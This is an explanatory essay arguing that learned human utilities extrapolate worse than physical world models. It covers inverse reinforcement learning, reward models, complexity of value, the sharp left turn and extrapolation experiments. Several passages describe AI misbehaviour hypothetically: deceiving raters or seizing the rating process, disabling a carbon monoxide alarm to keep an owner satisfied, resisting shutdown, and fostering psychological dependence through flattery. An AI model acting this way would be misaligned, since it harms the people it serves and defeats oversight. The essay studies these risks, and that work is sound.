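# Learning Human Utilities Under Distribution Shift: Why Values Are Harder to Extrapolate Than Physics

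## What does it mean to learn human utilities, and when is a state outside the data?

Value learning is the area of AI research that tries to infer what people value from what they do, what they say, and which of two options they pick. It is needed for tasks such as answering email or running a business, which, unlike board games, have no built-in measure of success, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Doing these tasks well depends on what the user intended.

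An AI that acts for a person has to predict what each available action would lead to, and it has to judge how good those results would be. A *world model* does the predicting. It is a rule, learned or known in advance, that gives the probability of each next state, where a state is a full description of the relevant part of the world at one moment. A *utility function* does the judging: it assigns each state a number for how much the person values it. Together they give every action a score:

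score(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′)

Here s is the present state, a is an action, and s′ is a possible next state. P(s′ | s, a) is the world model's probability for s′ after a, U(s′) is the utility of s′, and the sum Σ runs over every possible s′. The AI takes the action with the highest score. If the world model is wrong, the AI gets a result it did not foresee, whereas if the utility function is wrong, it gets a result that it foresaw but that appalls the person.

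Representing everything a person cares about as one number is a strong assumption. The usual justification is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with human judgements, warns that real preferences fit those conditions poorly, because they drift with experience and can change with how the options are displayed on a screen. Most of the field makes the assumption anyway. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) states the premise that people have a hidden reward function behind their preferences, or that it is reasonable to model them as if they did.

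The claim at issue is that U extrapolates worse than P. In states unlike those in the training data, a learner's knowledge of what people would want degrades more than its knowledge of how the world changes. "Physics" is shorthand here for the world model. Two published claims come close to this one. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a forum essay, argues that a model that acts smart on its training data will usually act smart elsewhere, but that the same isn't true of acting in line with human values. Leike and colleagues wrote that distribution shift is a more severe problem for a learned reward function than for the agent's policy, and that retraining can sometimes repair the policy if the reward function is still sound. Neither claim is specifically about predicting physics, so neither establishes that U extrapolates worse than P.

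### A robot, a rug and a charger

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate their theory with a robot on a grid of squares with a rug, where the owner may care about keeping the robot off the rug, keeping the rug clean and getting the robot to its goal. Adding a charger at the goal and some invented scores gives an example that can be used to define the basic terms. The *state* is the square the robot stands on, together with the condition of the room. An *action* is a step in one of four directions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state. The *reward function* scores each step, with −1 for any step, a further −4 if the step lands on the rug, and +10 for reaching the charger. A route's total score determines its rank. The straight route takes three steps, one of them on the rug, and totals 3. A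 detour over bare floor takes five steps and totals 5, so the detour is better.

The world model in this room is trivial, since a step forward moves the robot one square forward. The robot could learn this in an afternoon by moving around on its own. But it could not learn the −4 without evidence from the owner, however long it explored, because the way the robot moves does not determine that value.

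### Evidence from demonstrations

Suppose the owner steers the robot by remote control and takes the detour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour like this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites the two motives Ng and Russell gave for IRL in 2000: modelling how people and animals learn, and building agents that behave successfully in some domain. A designer could instead have the robot copy the owner's moves, but Ng and Russell noted that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly, which might help in a new setting. A robot that has memorised "left, forward, forward" fails when somebody moves the furniture, whereas one that has learned a penalty for crossing the rug can plan a new route. The survey also quotes a favourable assessment of IRL in driving, where inferred reward functions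 have guided self-driving vehicles in environments they had not seen. Researchers in this field therefore tend to regard reward functions as generalising well, but they are comparing them with copied behaviour, which tells us little about how they compare with physics.

To reason backwards, a learner needs a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule that links a person's reward function to what the person does. One of the commonest is the Boltzmann rule:

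P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward to come if the person takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards; researchers usually count later rewards for somewhat less. The symbol exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means "proportional to": dividing by the sum of exp(β Q) over all the available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains, and as β grows towards infinity all the probability moves to the optimal actions. (Reinforcement learning researchers call Q a "value", which has nothing to do with values in the moral sense. Lambert notes that papers do not always keep the two apart.)

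In the example, Q is 5 for setting out on the detour and 3 for setting out across the rug. With β = 1, the rule gives the detour a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), about 88 per cent. Under a rival hypothesis with no penalty for crossing the rug, the straight route totals 7 and the detour's probability is only 12 per cent. Seeing the owner take the detour once therefore favours a penalty of 4 over no penalty by about 7 to 1, and seeing it twice by about 55 to 1. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes the general method, which multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed actions under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

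Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential rule by assuming that a person gets, on average, within some margin ε of the best possible reward, and then choosing the probability distribution that assumes nothing else about that person. A more careless person has a larger ε and therefore a smaller β. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more doubtful about inferring rewards from behaviour this way, because several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour and no simple rule captures how people's preferences lead to what they do.

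### Evidence from comparisons

A demonstration requires the owner to know how to do the task. A comparison asks for less: the owner looks at two results and picks one. Developers of language models rely on this kind of evidence in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Lambert gives the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i ≻ j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

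P(i ≻ j) is the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j, and r_i and r_j are the items' scores. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts the difference r_i − r_j into this probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference. To build a *reward model*, developers typically take a language model, attach a small output layer that produces one number for a whole response, and adjust the network so that the responses people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the data.

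The 88 per cent appears again because the two formulas are closely related. Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, with a probability that rises exponentially with reward. In a comparison, the set contains two routes. In a demonstration, it contains every route the person could have taken, which is why a demonstration rules out more reward functions in their grid. When both routes in a comparison end at the goal, the owner's choice gives no information about how much the goal matters. The same scheme covers a push that corrects the robot's path, a press of the off switch, and even a row of shoes by the door, since somebody must have cared enough to line them up. The scheme remains standard, usually with one fixed β for the noisiness of all human feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes letting β vary.

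### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the system is used. Some differences are far worse than others, and *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) separates them with definitions based on the *support* of the training data, the set of situations that the data can contain.

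**Familiar states at new frequencies.** The robot trained in a dry summer, when its wheels were occasionally muddy, and must now work through a wet autumn, when they are often muddy. Netanyahu and colleagues point out that guarantees on average error exist as long as the ratio of new to old frequencies stays bounded. For example, if no situation becomes more than ten times as common, the average error can grow at most tenfold.

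**New combinations of familiar features.** Suppose the data include muddy wheels on bare floor and clean wheels on the rug, but never muddy wheels on the rug. If the owner's penalties add up, 1 for mud and 4 for the rug, the robot can compute 5 for a muddy rug. But an owner who can wipe the floor but can't wash an antique rug might rate it at 50. Netanyahu and colleagues prove that learning can carry over to unseen combinations when the training data cover enough of the other combinations and the true function has "low-rank" structure. Roughly, this means that each feature can be described by a short list of numbers, and multiplying two features' lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the right answer for every pair. They write that without some such assumption, an unseen combination may be as hard as any other state outside the support.

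**States outside the support.** Strictly, an unseen combination of familiar ingredients is already outside the support. The extreme case is a state with an ingredient that the data never contained. A neural network's predictions can then be arbitrarily poor unless its designers build in further knowledge of the domain, which is sometimes possible. A straight line fitted to a linear process stays accurate however far it extends beyond the data, and software that builds in the physics of image formation can render a scene from viewpoints that no camera covered. How well a learned utility function works in a new state therefore depends on whether human values have such structure and whether a learner can find it.

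Suppose the new ingredient is a scorpion on the rug, and the reward function could assign scorpions a value of either 0 or −1,000. If no scorpion has ever appeared in the house, and no available action could have led to one, the owner's past steering has exactly the same probability under both values, so the learner keeps whatever it assumed about scorpions at the start.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) says he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had a chance to show it, say by running away. He defines a value as an outcome paired with the judgement a person would make on encountering it, so people can value things they have never thought about. Let V be all of a person's values and S the part the person can communicate. A learner could match V perfectly on S and still be wrong about the rest.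 De Font-Reaulx calls this the *value generalization problem* and distinguishes it from the older problem that one action can have several explanations. For example, Ben might take a can of anchovies from the shelf because he wants anchovies or because he thinks it is tuna. Even an AI that interpreted all of Ben's actions correctly would lack direct evidence about outcomes on which he never acted.

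Data from other people fill some of the gap. Spotify, for example, can often predict whether a listener will like a band they have never heard. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this scales, because many values depend on personal circumstances and because no one has yet responded to a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe. He does think a learner can get further by reasoning from known values to unknown ones. Whether a state is outside the data also depends on the learner's evidence. A learner that has observed only one household may never have seen anyone react to a scorpion, but one with access to a library can read about many people recoiling from them.

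### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much a gap in the data matters depends on what the AI is for. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, good enough that an AI maximising it could make the world better for people than they could themselves. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* gives a test: if humanity disappeared tomorrow, such an AI could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. A narrow value learner learns only the goals someone is currently pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or removing a bug without adding new ones.

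The ambitious kind is more exposed to shift, partly because its utility function has to cover so much. Arbital's examples include population ethics (how to weigh lives that may or may not come into existence), which creatures to care about, and technologies nobody has foreseen. De Font-Reaulx similarly points out that an AI needs to be right about more outcomes as its power to influence them grows. An AI that only chooses the next song needs to be right about very few.

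Maximising makes the problem worse. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* describes a planner with an imperfect reward model as an adversary to that model, because the planner's search for high scores pushes the model off the distribution it learned from. Suppose the model wrongly assigns +1,000 to some bizarre state. An appointment-booking assistant will probably never reach that state, but a maximiser searches for states with such high scores. A narrow system can also keep collecting data and asking its users as conditions change. If its job is only to imitate a person, Skalse and Abate note, the inferred reward function need not match the person's real preferences, as long as it helps the system imitate them.

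*What is ambitious value learning?* assumes unlimited data, including the power to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and observe what happens. Under this assumption no state lies outside the data, so distribution shift does not arise. A reader objected in the comments that someone given different experiences becomes a different person with different values, so the observations might never fit one consistent utility function. The author suggested starting from the present person with real memories intact, but conceded that if the objection holds in general, the search for a true utility function is doomed.

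The narrow approach may not avoid the problem either. Arbital defends it by arguing that an AI could learn robust intermediate goals, such as keeping its user in effective control, and pursue them as inventively as it can. The same essay grants that people will eventually want plans no human would have thought of, and that it is unclear whether anything short of the ambitious approach can supply them safely. An assistant that plans a company's next ten years is still serving its user's stated goals, but many of the futures it has to compare will have no precedent in the user's behavior.

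## Why should human utilities be harder to extrapolate than physics?

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Physical laws are compact and hold everywhere, so an observation of a familiar state also tells a learner something about unfamiliar ones.
2. The mapping from physical states to utilities runs through a human brain and its history, so specifying it takes far more information.
3. A false belief about physics produces failed predictions, which expose it, while nothing outside people exposes a false belief about utilities.

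Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asserted something close to all three premises in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect highly capable AI to kill everyone. The premises matter at different times. In both physics and values, a wrong prediction about a new state can be corrected only once the state has come about, or once someone has described it to a person and asked about it. Until then, the learner depends on whatever structure it found in the old states.

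### Falling bodies

Suppose a learner drops a ball from heights of up to 1.8 metres, so that no fall lasts much longer than 0.6 seconds, and fits the law

d = gt²/2

Here d is the distance fallen in metres, t is the time in seconds, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The learner only has to estimate g, and a handful of drops is enough. The law then gives a distance for every t, including times far longer than any the learner has measured.

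Air resistance eventually makes these predictions inaccurate. Suppose this ball cannot fall faster than v = 50 metres per second through the air, and that resistance grows with the square of its speed. The true distance is then (v²/g) · ln cosh(gt/v), where ln is the natural logarithm and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine.

| Time falling | Distance by d = gt²/2 | Distance with air resistance |
|---|---|---|
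| 0.6 s | 1.764 m | 1.760 m |
| 3 s | 44.1 m | 41.8 m |
| 10 s | 490 m | 328 m |

For a fall lasting five times as long as the longest in the data, the simple law is still within 6 per cent of the true distance. At 10 seconds it overshoots by about half. The learner could not have predicted this error from the short falls, because at 0.6 seconds the two formulas differ by 4 millimetres, too little to detect with a handheld stopwatch. So physics has the usual curve-fitting problem that more than one formula fits the data.

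The missing piece, air resistance, is also compact, which helps. It adds one constant for this ball, and much the same equation applies to raindrops, cyclists and parachutes. A learner that has data on any of those has some evidence about long falls before it predicts one.

But compact laws don't make every prediction easy. The weather obeys well-understood laws, but forecasts more than a couple of weeks ahead are poor because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow. A learner may also fit its data without finding the law, so researchers have to test trained networks to see whether they have found it. The premise is therefore safer as a claim about physical laws than about any particular learned world model.

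### A thermostat

Now suppose the learner watches an owner set a thermostat, always between 18 and 24 °C and usually close to 21. Two utility functions for the temperature T fit this behaviour:

u₁(T) = −|T − 21|

u₂(T) = −(T − 21)²/3

u₁ and u₂ agree exactly at 18, 21 and 24 °C and never differ by more than 0.75 in between. At 45 °C, u₁ gives −24 and u₂ gives −192, a difference of 168.

Both functions rank all temperatures in the same order, but they can lead to different decisions when the learner has to weigh risks. Suppose a heating fault has a 1 per cent chance of taking the house to 45 °C, and preventing it would lower the owner's utility by 1 point. The expected loss from the fault is 0.24 under u₁ and 1.92 under u₂, so prevention is worthwhile only under u₂.

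More data from the same range would help a little. If the owner chooses noisily, as in the Bradley–Terry model, u₁ implies an 82 per cent chance of preferring 21 °C to 22.5 °C and u₂ implies 68 per cent, so enough comparisons would tell the two apart. But no number of comparisons in this range could separate u₁ from a function that equals u₁ up to 24 °C and drops sharply somewhere above it. Such a function is realistic because heatstroke is much worse than discomfort.

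The ball posed the same difficulty, since two formulas fitted the short falls. But the learner could also draw on evidence from other falling objects, because drag works the same way for a raindrop as for a ball. No known equation connects the owner's feelings about heat to the owner's feelings about rugs. Heat is an easy case, because human bodies fail at similar temperatures and a learner can find this out from medicine. It would learn less from medicine about how the owner would value a drug that made every temperature feel pleasant.

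A few underlying concerns, such as health, comfort and money, may explain most of what the owner wants, in which case utilities would have compact structure after all. In MIRI's list, however, Yudkowsky writes that there is a simple core that explains why intelligence works, but no such core of alignment, the property of an AI wanting what people want it to want. He gives little argument for this there, and whether he is right is one of the main cruxes.

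### Could good physics predict the owner's verdict?

Because a brain is a physical object, a good enough physical model could seemingly predict what the owner would say about a house at 45 °C or about the drug. Learning utilities would then seem to be just another part of learning about the world.

The usual answer is that the brain's state is complex, even though the laws governing it are simple. The learner needed two constants to predict the ball's fall, but to apply physics to the owner's neurons, it would need to know their current state. A commenter on the forum post *The heritability of human values* puts the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells, at roughly 100 trillion. Recording one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, and nobody can measure them all in a living person.

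This answer proves less than it seems to. People predict one another's reactions every day without knowing anything about synapses, so the part of the brain's state that matters for preferences must have a much shorter summary, at least on familiar subjects. World models also have to predict people. An assistant that sends a meeting request needs to predict whether the recipient will accept, and that depends on a brain just as a utility does. The contrast between U and P is therefore much weaker when P covers customers or voters than when it covers stones and batteries.

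A more serious difficulty is that even a perfect prediction of the owner's verdict might be the wrong thing to maximise. Suppose a faulty boiler is filling the house with carbon monoxide, which has no smell. The room is at 21 °C, and the owner, when asked, says everything is fine. A learner with a flawless model of physics and psychology would predict that answer. More generally, Yudkowsky argues that the people who rate an AI's outputs make systematic errors, so the best predictor of their ratings has to predict those errors too. He adds that an AI can obtain high ratings by deceiving the raters or by taking control of whatever produces the ratings. In the example, an assistant maximising the owner's verdict could switch off the carbon monoxide alarm.

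To fix this by predicting what the owner would say if fully informed, somebody has to decide which facts the imagined owner learns, how long the owner thinks about them, and which changes of mind count as learning and which as manipulation. Physics could in principle be used to predict the result of each procedure, but not to choose among them. Yudkowsky considers an AI that would pursue what people would want after this kind of idealised reflection, and he judges that target too complicated to teach at the first attempt.

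### How complex is value, and how fragile?

Yudkowsky's thesis of the *complexity of value* is a more precise version of the premise about information. The Alignment Forum's entry *Complexity of value* states the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. According to the thesis, even the shortest program that produces human values would be long, and a few simple rules could not replace it.

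The thesis of Arbital's *Complexity of value* is about an AI whose makers have to finish it "without further looking at humans". A value learner does look at humans, and an instruction to find out what people want might be short even if the answer is long, just as "look it up in the phone book" is short. *But exactly how complex and fragile*, a forum post whose writer professes confusion about the subject, likewise says the traditional argument is about the difficulty of writing down what kind of future people want. Writing that down requires thinking of everything in advance, which a learner doesn't have to do.

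Machine learning relies heavily on preferring simple hypotheses, which works well for the falling ball because the law that governs it is simple. If an accurate description of human values is long and irregular, the simplest function that fits the owner's behaviour will probably be wrong somewhere outside the data, and only evidence from people can supply the missing information.

According to the *fragility of value* thesis, values tolerate errors less well than a photograph does. A photograph takes millions of numbers to specify, but it would still be recognisable if many of them were slightly wrong. The Alignment Forum's entry compares values to a phone number, since dialling nine digits out of ten correctly doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to a friend. The main example in Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is boredom. A mind with almost every human value except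 the desire for novelty might find one best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might care about the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not about whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this is possible.

Each of these examples removes a whole dimension of value and puts a mind that optimises what is left in control of the future. The examples show that some small omissions would be disastrous under those conditions (Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every omission would be), but not that a learner would make them. A learner seems unlikely to miss boredom in particular, because people complain about it all the time. Mistakes about how far a familiar value extends seem more plausible. For example, a learner could know that people dislike repetition and still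 have no evidence about whether someone who lived for ten thousand years would want to forget things to enjoy them again.

The limits on what the genome can specify give a reason to doubt that values are so complicated. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner (2022) compares the genome to designers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will learn some concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows where in the network the concept will end up or how the network will encode it, so nobody can write code in advance that reads it out. Turner argues that the genome is in the same position with respect to the brain. A person's concept of death is learned, probably in no predictable place, so genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and produces fear.

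Genes can, however, build circuits that respond to signals from the senses, because those signals arrive at predictable places. For example, they could build a detector for cute faces that takes its input from the eye. Turner infers that genes hardcode only relatively simple machinery, and that people's more sophisticated values develop from it through learning. He considers whether genes could locate concepts because they usually form in the same positions relative to one another, but notes that the brains of people born blind have a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, yet blind people still care about others.

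Turner first gave a 4 per cent chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events, raised it to 8 per cent after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3. A reviewer of the post thought this far too confident. The reviewer argued that evolution built circuits for controlling the body long before it built the cortex, and that the cortex's concepts are tied to those circuits because it learns partly by predicting what they will do. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the bodily fear response. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked what evidence shows that the link extends to abstract concepts.

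Even if Turner is right, a compact genome doesn't imply that a person's values can be described compactly. The commenter who counted the synapses guesses that describing the brain's inherited reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. The rest comes from experience. Human values are therefore more like the weather than the falling ball, because simple rules act on a complicated state.

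The genome argument gives some grounds for optimism. If everyone's values grow from similar circuitry by similar learning, a learner needs to discover the common part only once, and it can use evidence about one person to predict another. Nearly everyone also ends up caring about other people, despite very different lives, which is encouraging. But to extrapolate from the circuitry itself, a learner would have to know what those thousands of lines contain, and nobody has written them.

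### "Reality hits back"

"When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," Yudkowsky writes in MIRI's list. After taking action a in state s, a learner observes the next state s′ and can score its world model's prediction by computing −log P(s′ | s, a). The result is near 0 if the model gave s′ a probability close to 1, and large if that probability was close to 0. Every observation yields such a score, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. U gets no such automatic check, since s′ doesn't come with a label giving its utility.

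The forum essay cited earlier for the claim that smart behaviour generalises better than aligned behaviour compares two flaws that an AI might pick up in training. One is a habit of expecting the answers to logarithm problems to begin with the digit 2. If the AI relies on this habit while modelling a suspension bridge in a storm, its results will contradict one another or its code won't run, and it can trace the error and ignore the habit next time. The other flaw comes from training data meant to teach kindness that also rewarded flattery. The AI ends up valuing things that seem nice, but also wanting people to depend on it psychologically. It may notice this desire, but it won't see a calculation fail and learn from that that the desire is a mistake. Whether it keeps the desire depends on what else it wants.

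This second example is about the AI's own goals. An AI that sincerely wants to learn its owner's utilities is better off, because it has a motive to look for its mistakes and can ask questions. The essay acknowledges this, but points out that developers would first have to instil that motive cleanly enough for it to dominate the AI's other desires.

In RLHF, human comparisons also correct a reward model, much as failed predictions correct a world model, and developers can collect comparisons in large numbers. Yudkowsky answers that a system can satisfy every test case in some range and still go wrong over a wider range. The falling ball shows that this is equally true of physics, since no measurement contradicted d = gt²/2 until somebody timed a long fall.

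The remaining asymmetry is that corrections about utilities are harder to get and less reliable than corrections about physics. When the ball falls for 10 seconds, anyone with a tape measure can find the error of 162 metres. When the house reaches 45 °C, the learner needs an owner who is conscious, understands the situation and is willing to answer. In the house with the faulty boiler, the correction might never come. This matters most in the states an AI should be most careful about, because some of them leave people unable to object.

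Learners can also improve without outside correction. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, notes that chess programs can use the rules to determine who won, and that software called a proof assistant can check a formal proof with complete reliability. Moral philosophy, law and running a business have no such check. But mathematicians built modern mathematics without proof assistants, because they could judge whether an idea made sense and fitted with everything else they knew. Byrnes calls this ability discernment, and observes that it improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers. He sees a kernel of truth in the cynical claim that the fields without such checks are exactly the ones that have made no progress in fifty years, but thinks it is much too strong.

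Discernment might let a thermostat learner that had settled on u₁ notice that a mild penalty at 45 °C makes no sense for an owner who cares about staying alive, and revise u₁ without any new data. But while a proof assistant can later confirm that mathematicians' judgement was good, the only standard for checking ethical judgement is again a human one. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a criterion for improving on human morals exists only in human brains. He also thinks that many different utility functions are stable under reflection, so a learner that began with the wrong one could make its views more consistent without getting any closer to what people want.

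### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts that an AI's skills will at some point extend far beyond its training, enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its good behaviour won't extend with them. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies many facts about adding up and sharing out apples. An AI therefore tends to move towards general competence from wherever it starts. That competence could serve many different goals, and no similarly strong force pulls the AI's goals towards those its makers intended.

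Soares imagines a team that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI follows instructions, lets certain characters remove it from the game, and answers moral questions correctly, so the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI rapidly becomes much more capable and begins to resist being shut down, because an AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end in the ancestral environment. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Their practical abilities, by contrast, worked well enough outside the ancestral environment to take them to the Moon.

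Human evolution is a single case, and natural selection had no foresight. Soares grants that developers who can see the problem coming have a better chance. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the sudden rise in human abilities had causes specific to evolution. In Byrnes's summary of the argument, humans pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals do, and language models already resemble humans in this respect, so no similar jump is still to come. Byrnes thinks this leaves out the ability to sort good ideas from bad ones and keep building on the good ones, which he thinks AI systems mostly lacked when he wrote. Like Pope, though, he considers evolution a poor analogy for training AI. Beren Millidge defends the reverse of Soares's claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities.

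The evolutionary story is also limited as a comparison between U and P because people who use condoms aren't necessarily ignorant of genetic fitness. Biologists understand it and can work out what would increase it in situations that none of their ancestors faced. Human knowledge of what natural selection favoured has generalised a long way, but the motivation to pursue it hasn't. Soares makes a similar distinction about AI. He says that language models doing as well on moral dilemmas as on other questions would be consistent with his view, because giving the right answer doesn't require caring about it.

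On Soares's account, an AI could extrapolate human utilities as well as it extrapolates physics and still not act on them, so his claim is weak evidence that utilities extrapolate worse. The distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it does disappear in one kind of system, where the designers train a reward model, freeze it and have a planner maximise its output. Any error in the estimate of what people want is then also an error in what the system pursues.

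## How well do learned models of physics and of human choice extrapolate in practice?

The laws of physics are compact, but that helps a learner extrapolate only if it finds them. Human choices might be predictable in new situations even if nobody knows a law behind them. Researchers have tested both kinds of prediction, but in different fields and units, so we can't compare the size of an error in a ball's speed with that of an error in the number of rail passengers. The tests are more useful for finding out what a learner needs in order to extrapolate at all.

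### Balls inside and outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video-generating networks on simulations of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a thrown ball falling. Each network receives the first three frames of a video, which are enough to work out how fast each ball is moving, and generates the rest. The researchers compared the speeds in the generated frames with the true speeds.

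The rolling ball keeps a constant speed, which is about the simplest law of motion there is. A network trained on 3 million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012 for sizes and speeds inside the training range, barely above the 0.010 that the measuring procedure gives on perfect videos. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the out-of-range error. For a smaller network, it fell from 0.433 to 0.328 when the training set grew from 30,000 videos to 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million.

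The networks seemed to imitate the most similar training video instead of applying a rule. A network trained only on fast balls tended to speed up slow ones. When the researchers added mirror-image videos, in which the fast balls rolled the other way, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the third frame. In another test, every red object in the training data was a ball and every blue object was a square. In all 1,400 test cases, the network turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares.

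Gaps within the range of the training data did less harm than test values outside that range. A network trained only on very slow and very fast balls got the speeds in between wrong, but began to predict them correctly as the gap narrowed. In collisions, errors on new pairs of speeds were close to those on familiar pairs when training examples surrounded the new pair, but large when it lay outside the training data.

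Results for new combinations of familiar objects fell in between. The scenes contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and sticks. The researchers held back ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Human judges found 67 per cent of the videos of unseen combinations physically implausible when the network had trained on 6 combinations, 18 per cent when it had trained on 30, and 10 per cent when it had trained on 60. For combinations in the training data, the figure stayed at 2 or 3 per cent. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety, but the number of training videos also rose, from 0.6 million to 6 million, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity.

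These networks were small by current standards and saw only cartoon-like shapes, but it isn't clear that larger systems trained on real footage avoid the problem. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that current video generators learn regularities associated with physical behaviour, such as objects falling, but that nothing in them enforces physical laws.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

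Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found a law of gravity that explained the ellipses and applied to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions well has also learned Newton's law. This tests extrapolation to a new task, whereas Kang and colleagues tested extrapolation to new states.

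Researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. They then trained it to predict a new quantity, the gravitational force on a planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system. It predicted the other forces poorly. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them, so a network that already used masses and distances should have learned to predict it quickly.

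To find out what the network was doing instead, the researchers trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied *symbolic regression*, in which software searches for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not include distance. A comparison learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. Its task was easier, because the transformer had to infer the masses from the motion. Even so, if the transformer had consistently used a single wrong law, all five samples would have yielded the same wrong formula.

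The same researchers found a possible explanation in the board game Othello. They trained networks on move-by-move records of 20 million games, and most of the moves the networks then proposed were legal. But when the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often made errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged, which suggests it had learned only as much about the board as its training task required. Different sequences of moves can also lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns something new. On a measure of this where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than an identical network that hadn't been trained on any games (0.71). Training on the games did improve the scores of four other types of network, but none scored above 0.69.

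An AI could still rely on the orbit predictions if it only needed to know where the planets will be in solar systems like those in the training data. It would have a problem if it had to plan a spacecraft's route, because that depends on forces that training didn't require the network to get right.

### Recovering the law itself

Other methods do find the law. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on 30 years of NASA data on the motion of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). The network had a separate component for the force between each pair of bodies, and two of Newton's laws of motion were built in: a body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, and two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions. It had to learn the masses, and how force depends on distance, from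 the data.

The team then applied symbolic regression to the network's force component. Of more than a hundred million candidate formulas, Newton's law of gravitation best balanced accuracy and simplicity. When the team replaced the force component with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from about 9 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

Because the network and the formula came from the same data, comparing them isolates what the explicit law adds. The team tested both on the three years after the training period. The network's predicted orbits began to drift off course after several months, while the formula with the re-estimated masses was as accurate as Newtonian gravity with the true masses. This is a mild shift, since the test used the same bodies at later dates. Lemos and colleagues argue that the formula should hold at any scale, even for galaxies,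 because it is correct, whereas the network is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data. They did not test the formula at other scales, though few people would think Newton's law needed such a test.

Lemos and colleagues say they could recover the law of gravity only because they had built in the laws of motion and the fact that physics is the same in every direction. Vafa and colleagues, whose transformer had no such help, also see built-in domain knowledge as a promising remedy. Even with the right law, Lemos and colleagues estimated the masses of Mercury and Venus poorly, because these planets have no moons and barely affect anything else in the data.

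### Forecasting a railway that did not exist

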